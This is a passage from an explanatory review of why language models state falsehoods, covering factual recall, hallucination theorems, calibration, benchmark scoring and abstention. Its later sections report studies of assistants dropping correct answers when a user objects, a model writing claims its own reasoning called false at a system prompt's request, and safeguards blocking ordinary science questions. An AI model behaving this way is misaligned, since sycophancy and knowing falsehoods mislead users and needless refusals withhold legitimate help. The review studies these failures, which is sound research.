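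Part of this increase could come from thinking mode itself, since the model may have had more training in that mode. To check, the researchers used the filler sentence only once. This worked less well than the full-length filler, so the extra computation does contribute. For example, without thinking, the model answered that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. It gave the right year, 2018, after the long filler but not after the short one.

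On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. It never matched the benefit of real thinking, so the content of the thinking text must matter too.

To study the content of the model's thinking, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts it mentioned. They removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, then gave the model the rest as a short list. Even with thinking off, the list helped much more than filler of similar length. When thinking was on and the list replaced the thinking text, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with its full thinking.

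Researchers use the term "factual priming" when stating related facts helps a model recall an answer. When they asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied the list without the tenth king. When they supplied filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

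### When the recalled facts are false

The model generates the facts that prime its answer, and these facts can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in up to 100 thinking texts per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of the final answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking text were true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

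Hard questions could explain some of this difference, since they make both false facts and wrong answers more likely. The researchers therefore compared texts with and without false facts for the same question. They plotted one success rate against the other and took a slope below 1 (0.84 and 0.86 on the two tests) as a sign that false facts still reduced accuracy. This is weak evidence, because random variation in the rates would also lower the slope. A false fact could plausibly lead the model to a wrong answer, but changing individual facts in the thinking text would be a better test.

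Keeping only the thinking texts in which the model mentioned facts and got all of them right would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 percent. This is not yet practical, because checking the facts required a web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead. The result would be more useful for training, where developers could reward a model for recalling true facts before it answers.

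### Training models to search their own memory

Two studies from 2026 improved recall through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training makes its more successful attempts more likely.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) showed that models do not retrieve stored facts as well as they could. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons by default, scored about 1 point higher on factual questions when "think step-by-step" was added to the prompt, but no higher on mathematics. Ma and Hewitt then trained the model on TriviaQA questions, rewarding only the form and correctness of the final answer. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent, and its score on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, rose from 30.7 to 34.9 percent. On the harder SimpleQA, its score rose only from 3.5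 to 4.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer but did not look clearly better. It often reached the right answer sooner. Text can help the model recall a fact even if a reader would not recognise that text as an argument.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer without thinking first. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the test answers from this training. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2 to 46.4 percent on Natural Questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions left it at 29.5 percent, so the gain probably did not come from learning the answer format.

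To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Training was more likely to correct an error if the right answer had appeared more often in these samples. It corrected about 52 percent of errors where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6 to 13 percent where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the models found nearly as many right answers before training as after. Training had mostly turned answers the models rarely gave into their usual ones.

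The most useful training questions were those whose right answer had never appeared in the 128 samples. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83 percent of the full gain. The model still produced some of these answers during its many attempts in training, and each success made the next more likely.

This method also failed to meaningfully improve any of the three main models on SimpleQA, where they started at 4 to 5 percent accuracy. The models may not have stored the facts, or they may have produced right answers too rarely for training to reward them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

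### Does storage or access limit accuracy?

Li found that closed-book scores rise by about 16 points with every tenfold increase in parameters. That gain should be small if the best models have already stored nearly everything. On the most obscure of the seven tiers in that test, the best models score only 22 to 28 percent, partly by guessing.

The choice of facts explains much of the disagreement. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages, a source that developers are likely to favour in training. They chose facts that models had probably encoded so that they could measure small models too. Li's hard tiers hold only questions that weaker models got wrong. A model that has encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts therefore may not have stored the founding year of an obscure museum.

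The two tests also measure different things. Li's questions come without the original passage, so a model could answer wrongly either because it didn't store the fact or because it couldn't recall it. The Gemma results suggest that larger models are better at both storage and recall. If so, part of the 16-point gain comes from better recall, and the gain overstates how much more a larger model stores.

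Li's comparison of thinking and non-thinking versions of 30 models suggests that models lack some of the facts they get wrong and fail to produce others that they have stored. Thinking added 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains on the third and fourth tiers and none on the seventh. This pattern is consistent with models storing many moderately obscure facts but few of the most obscure. But on the sixth tier, thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 16.5 to 46.4 percent, so its weights probably contained many facts that it had seemed to lack.

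Yang and colleagues' results show how much model size and recall training can each raise scores on easier questions. Before the training, Qwen 2.5 scored 21.4 percent on Natural Questions with 7 billion parameters and 34.6 percent with 72 billion. Training raised the smaller model's score to 34.1 percent, almost the same gain as from using ten times as many parameters. It raised the larger model's score to 49.6 percent, so the advantage of size did not shrink.

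For well-documented facts, recall is now the main limit on the strongest models. For very obscure ones, storage is probably still a limit, though the evidence is less direct. A better test would be to have large models complete the source passages for Li's hardest questions. If they could, better recall could improve their answers considerably. If they could not, they would need more parameters, more training text about those facts, or a document that contains them.

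## Mathematical arguments for why pre-trained models state falsehoods

A pre-trained model would still make some factual errors even if it stored and recalled facts better. Some facts never appear in its training text, and pre-training teaches it to imitate writers who mostly knew their subject. Since 2023, researchers have proved theorems about how many errors follow from these two conditions alone, and about whether any model could avoid them.

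### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers facts that no rule could predict, such as where someone ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. It proves that a calibrated model must state falsehoods of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in the kind of text it learned from. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because, if the model gave a group of statements too much probability in total, scaling that probability down would lower the loss.

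The once-seen share matters because it estimates how much the training text left out. The method goes back to Alan Turing and also applies to unseen species. If a collector catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the catch can stand in for the next one caught. It would be new to the other 999 exactly when it is the only one of its species, which is true of 200 in 1,000.

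The same reasoning applies to facts in place of species. If 20 percent of the factual statements in the training text give a fact that appears only once there, then about 20 percent of the statements in fresh text from the same sources would be new to the model. To be calibrated, the model has to give unseen statements about 20 percent of its probability. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

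In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with at least 99 percent probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$M$ is the once-seen share, $F$ is the number of true facts, $H$ is the number of plausible falsehoods and $n$ is the number of training documents.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the documents are independent samples from sources that never change. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that, given the training text, all statements missing from it are equally likely to be true. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, so real training should usually produce more errors. But Kalai and Vempala allow that some features of real text, such as several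 facts in one document, might produce fewer.

They also showed that the bound cannot be much higher in general. A model that repeats the facts it has seen with total probability $1 - M$ and spreads the remaining $M$ evenly over everything else is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most $M$.

### A worked example with birthdays

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then $M$ is 20 percent. About a fifth of the birthday statements a calibrated model writes will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. With 365 dates to choose from, it will get about 364 in 365 of those wrong, giving an overall error rate of about 19.9 percent.

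$M$ is a share of statements, not of people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, $M$ is 2/10, even though two of the three people have birthdays that appear only once.

The 2023 formula is too loose to prove this result. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is $300/364$, or 82 percent, and the bound falls below zero. It works better for lunches, where the possible falsehoods are far more numerous. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a tighter version that also covers prompts and "I don't know":

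$$\text{error rate} \geq M - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

$E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $E = 364$ and $N$ = 100 million, the middle terms come to 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A calibrated model must then get at least 18 percent of its answers wrong.

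The bound in this version holds even if the training text includes honest examples of "I don't know". A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as it appears in the training text. Where the text would contain an answer, the model produces one too, whether or not it has the information.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of training facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to some training examples. Doing this to 312 examples, about 6 percent of the training set, halved hallucination in some cases. This fits the formula, in which miscalibration lowers the bound on hallucination.

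### Writing a statement and judging it

Kalai and colleagues also extended the argument from unpredictable facts to errors of any kind. Their proof uses the language model to classify statements as valid or invalid.

The classifier takes a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Let $V$ be the number of valid statements and $E$ the number of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model would write it with a probability above $1/E$. Then

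$$\text{error rate in writing} \geq 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the classifier accepts an error. The model writes that error with probability above $1/E$, but it appears in the test with probability $1/(2E)$, so it is at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects some valid statements. These are twice as common in the training distribution as in the test, and a calibrated model must give statements at or below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Valid statements can take up at most $V/E$ of that total, because each has probability at most $1/E$, and the rest goes to errors.

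If we leave out "I don't know" for simplicity, a model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of $1/365$. This is below the classifier's threshold of $1/364$, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is $\frac{1}{2}$. The bound is therefore $2 \times \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{364}$, or 99.7 percent, and the model's actual error rate, $364/365$, is also 99.7 percent.

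This helps explain why pre-trained models spell well but invent birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so the bound is close to zero. A classifier can also fail because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

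The inequality gives only a minimum rate of false statements, so a model can be good at judging whether statements are true and still write false ones. For example, Gemma ranked the correct maker of the Volvo B58 above the wrong ones but never wrote the correct answer.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess too often because developers choose them by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it should always answer to maximize its expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of $1/365$. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I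 don't know", and the tenth might give it less credit than an answer containing factual errors.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}.$$

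This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. The table gives the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
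| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80 percent confident should therefore answer at $t = 0.5$ and abstain at $t = 0.9$.

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more, answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

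The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models (Gemini's fell from 71 to 61 percent), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers in the question, the method raised all four scores. It also raised them when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so the penalty mattered more here than announcing it. Announcing the penalty still improved all four models' scores without the double-checking.

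The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but how strongly test scores affect the models that developers release is an empirical question. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on this test, so developers can resist the pressure to guess.

### Abstention and facts that follow patterns

The once-seen bound applies to base models, meaning models that have only been pre-trained. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this limit and warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Later training can make a model more truthful while making it less calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, likewise calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain.

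Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the main assumptions of the 2023 theorem, they proved that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot prevent this while the model still innovates, so the model can avoid hallucinating only by repeating what it has seen or abstaining.

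That conclusion depends on unseen statements being equally likely to be true, and they often are not. A person's name can suggest a nationality, and a model that has learned arithmetic can write a correct sum that nobody has written before. The bounds are therefore most convincing for birthdays, identification numbers and similar details, and much weaker for facts that a model can partly infer.

In another respect the bounds are too low for real models. They ignore forgetting, so a model that had seen a fact once could always state it correctly. Real models usually need many exposures, so a base model's error rate on rare facts may be well above the once-seen share. That share also depends on how often facts appear in the training text, and users may ask about obscure facts more or less often than they appear there.

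The theory does not easily explain why models often invent references. Authors, publishers and indexes all list the same paper, so few references should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

### Errors from limited memory

Guo and Li (2026) developed the capacity explanation into a theorem in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. Their result also complicates the reply that models can simply abstain. They consider a model that has seen every fact and may reject anything it does not recognise. Its only task is to distinguish the stored facts from all other plausible statements, using as little memory as possible.

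Suppose it accepts every stored fact and wrongly accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of the other statements. When facts are random and vastly outnumbered by falsehoods, the memory needed is at least

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits per fact}.$$

To accept only 1 percent of falsehoods, a model needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact. Accepting only 0.1 percent takes about 10 bits, and each further halving takes one more. If the model also rejects half of the true facts, it needs only about 2.3 bits per fact to keep the rate of accepted falsehoods at 1 percent. Abstention can therefore reduce hallucination, but with fixed memory the model may have to withhold facts it has seen.

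Guo and Li also proved that a model with limited memory minimises the usual kind of training loss by being confident about every fact and equally confident about some falsehoods. Small transformers trained on random strings showed this tendency, as did larger models fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs). The theorem matters less for a model with ample memory. Guo and Li argue that even large models may have little memory available for random facts, because learning grammar and reasoning lowers the loss more. This seems plausible, but they did not measure how much memory a commercial assistant devotes to such facts.

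### Theorems that cover every computable model

Other work concludes that no model can avoid hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input. They prove that no computable model can learn all computable functions, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens this result by proving that, for some ground truth, every language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

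The idea behind such results is to number all possible models and all possible inputs, then choose a correct answer to input 1 that differs from model 1's answer, a correct answer to input 2 that differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50, for example, is then wrong on input 50 and every later input.

This ground truth is constructed only to make the models fail, and nothing suggests that facts such as birthdays or capital cities resemble it. The definition of hallucination is also broader than the usual one, since "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the ground truth is a different answer.

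*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) analyzes how often an algorithm must make errors when it sees examples from an unknown set of strings and has to produce new members of that set. For some collections of possible sets, an algorithm can succeed with only finitely many errors. For others, the long-run error rate cannot fall below a certain level, and in some cases that level is 100 percent. These results concern abstract collections and don't give an error rate for questions that people ask.

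A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs but still be wrong very rarely. For example, a model that failed only on inputs numbered with perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) would fail infinitely often, but on only 1,000 of the first million inputs.

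## Tests of whether a model can tell when it is wrong

A false answer does less harm if the user can see that the model had low confidence in it. This requires a measure of confidence that is low when the model is wrong, and the model has to act on that measure by hedging or abstaining. Many current models have a usable measure of confidence but still answer when it is low.

### A small calibration example

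Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

A calibrated model would be right 60 percent of the time when it states 60 percent. This one is overconfident at every level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the questions:

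$$0.40 \times 10 + 0.30 \times 10 + 0.30 \times 15 = 11.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A confidence score can have a small calibration error and still not be useful. The model got 65 answers right, so if it had stated 65 percent every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the user would not know which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Uninformative scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. The model in the table gets 0.65.

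### Reading confidence from a model

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. This probability is hard to interpret for open questions because it is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters by listing the possible answers in the prompt and having the model reply with a letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. The result depended on the format, since replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

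For open questions, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true. The probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks, and worked better with larger models. But models tended to judge their own answers plausible, and their judgements were well calibrated only when the prompt contained examples. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question helped, presumably because a wrong answer looks less convincing beside alternatives.

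Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained to do this on TriviaQA could partly predict which mathematics and programming questions they would get right, but the probabilities they gave were poorly calibrated. The predicted probability of a correct answer also rose when the prompt contained a relevant document.

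A model trained to predict whether it will answer correctly might only learn which questions are hard for every model. One test of this compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so this is modest evidence that a model can detect which facts it has stored itself.

Users of a closed assistant often cannot see token probabilities, but they can ask it to give its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. The three methods can give quite different figures. For example, a model might assign the tokens of "1938" a probability of 0.55, give its confidence as 90 percent, and answer "1938" in six attempts out of ten.

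Agreement between answers works well as a test when a model is guessing, because its guesses tend to vary, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent as the maker of the Volvo B58, so it would look fairly confident by this method. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) compares agreement and calibration with other ways of deciding when to abstain, such as extra training, special prompts and having several models check one another.

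### What conversational fine-tuning does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but that a simple adjustment to the temperature largely repaired this. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides a model's raw scores $z$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 99 percent at $T = 1$, it gives that option 86 percent at $T = 2.5$. Raising the temperature can correct general overconfidence, but it keeps the options in the same order, so it cannot help a model that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

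OpenAI reported a similar loss in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a subset of the multiple-choice test MMLU, expected calibration error rose from 0.007 in the pre-trained model to 0.074 after further training, which is an average gap of about 7 percentage points between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Preference training rewards the response that people like best, whether or not the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

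Stated percentages seem to remain better calibrated after this training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, also from 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues asked fine-tuned models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to state their confidence in words or numbers. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the error. But when OpenAI researchers later asked models for percentages on harder factual questions, the percentages were consistently too high, although answers with higher percentages were more often correct.

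### SimpleQA and its verified successor

Those harder questions came from SimpleQA, which Jason Wei, Nguyen Karina and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each written to have a single answer that does not change. A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers kept a question only if the two answers agreed. They also chose questions that at least one version of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had got wrong, which makes the test hard but somewhat unfair to those models.

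A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2 percent of the questions right and 60.8 percent wrong, and declined almost none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 percent right and 36.1 percent wrong, and declined 35 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore ranks higher if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, although GPT-4o got more questions right. The same reversal occurs with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

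In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions with unreliable answers, and balanced the topics. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2 percent correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the model. Models have therefore improved a great deal on such questions since 2024, though contamination could explain part of the gain, because the original questions and answers are public.

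### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is meant to test knowledge that people use at work. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The researchers keep most of the questions private, which makes it less likely that models have been trained on them.

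The models have no search tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and saying that it is not certain of the value counts as an abstention by the model.

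If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it fails to answer correctly. The rest are questions where it abstains or is partly right. A model with 90 percent accuracy and a 50 percent hallucination rate therefore gives a false answer to only 5 percent of all questions.

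A model can also get a low rate by answering almost nothing. On one version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1 percent. The net score has a related weakness. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth when the test appeared in November 2025, ahead of 33 of the 36 models tested.

### More correct answers and more false ones

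The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score. The table combines results from the launch paper and later Artificial Analysis leaderboards and articles. All figures except the net score are rounded percentages of the questions. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
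|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

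Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, gave both more correct answers and more false ones than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2 percent, against 65.4 percent for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6 percent, against 63.6 percent. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model failed to get right gives the share of false answers:

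$$0.726 \times 32.8 = 23.8\%, \qquad 0.636 \times 34.6 = 22.0\%.$$

Out of every thousand questions, the newer model therefore got about 18 more right and 18 more wrong, so its net score did not change. These totals don't show whether it learned more facts or just attempted more of the questions it was unsure about and got half of them right.

Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests, according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

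The two Gemini 3 models differ mainly in how often they answer when they do not have the right answer. Artificial Analysis put their accuracy at 56 and 55 percent, but the newer model gave just over half as many false answers. Developers can evidently make a model give far fewer false answers without storing more facts in it or losing many correct answers. GPT-5.5 then reached the highest accuracy, 57 percent, but Artificial Analysis ranked it only third by net score because it answered nearly every question.

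In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its AA-Omniscience benchmark, replacing the easiest questions and those that had been published, and correcting ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version at first, with a net score of 48. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since taken first place on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with 54. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11 percent, which together with its net score implies that it answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly. Fable 5.1's share of correct answers is 9 percentage points higher than Carbon's, but it gives nearly five times as many wrong answers.

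Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a false answer. The net score deducts one point for each false answer, which by the threshold rule suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model is more than 50 percent sure. Fable 5.1 scores higher if there is no penalty, and Carbon overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about half a point. At 9 points, the penalty for a 90 percent threshold, Carbon would score about 18 per hundred questions and Fable 5.1 about −130. This comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more if the prompt had specified such a large penalty.

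Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 4 percent, but its net score is outside the top three. With that rate and a net score no higher than 46, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Leading models still score lower on factual questions than on reasoning questions. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, is split evenly between the two. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, but 58 and 50 percent respectively on the knowledge half. Model size probably matters for factual questions too, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was strongly related to AA-Omniscience accuracy among open-weight models.

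### Caution and ignorance look alike

A model scores zero for accuracy on a question whether it lacks the fact or has it but declines to answer. Li estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in heavily safety-tuned models. A model can also gain accuracy by answering more often, without storing any more facts. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain and has a hallucination rate of 50 percent. If its accuracy is higher than that of a more cautious Claude model, answering more often may explain some of the difference.

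Models sometimes refuse questions for reasons unrelated to doubt. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block certain questions about biology and other sensitive subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond when an older Claude model answered the blocked questions, and 56 percent when each blocked question counted as a failure.

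Counting abstentions separately from hallucinations helps distinguish models that give acceptable responses equally often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on descriptions of people, places and other entities, and each gave acceptable responses to 38.8 percent of the questions. Llama abstained on about 31 percent and hallucinated on 30 percent, while Gemma abstained on fewer than 3 percent and hallucinated on 58.7 percent. Three other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, abstained on about half of the questions or more, which makes a model safer but much less useful.

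To judge whether a model abstains on the right questions, researchers also need to know what it would have answered. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20. When researchers make it answer those 20, it gets 5 right and 15 wrong. The precision of its abstention is 75 percent, because 15 of the 20 abstentions prevented an error. The recall is 60 percent, because it avoided 15 of 25 possible errors. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* uses both measures. If the model had abstained on 20 questions at random, only about 25 percent of its abstentions would have prevented an error.

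Another test is to ask a model about things that do not exist, since it should never supply an answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about invented concepts. They hallucinated 33.4 percent of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. A model can therefore often recognise that a term is unfamiliar, yet still define it when the question assumes it exists. The rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3. However, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their success came from declining to answer more often in general.

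### When the user objects

In conversation, a user may dispute a correct answer. A model that could tell when it was right would keep that answer, but single questions do not test this.

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked five assistants factual questions, then replied to each answer that they did not think it was right and asked if the assistant was sure. The assistants often apologised and changed correct answers. The worst, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. The objection contained no evidence, so a well-calibrated model should barely have changed its confidence. The researchers attributed part of the problem to preference training, because human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user to a correct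 one.

Changing an answer is useful when the first one was wrong, so a fair test of how a model responds to objections must compare its accuracy before and after them. Philippe Laban and colleagues did this in their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, which covered ten models and seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percent. Every model was less accurate after being challenged, so each gave up right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of such exchanges reduced the drop in accuracy by 60 percent.

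These models are several generations old. A more recent result comes from MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure from the user or the system prompt (a developer's instructions placed before the conversation). On 904 prompts, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When system prompts called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its thinking text described these claims as false and as causing little harm. Better calibration would not fix this problem, because the model still has the fact and is no less sure of it.

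### Accuracy over many turns

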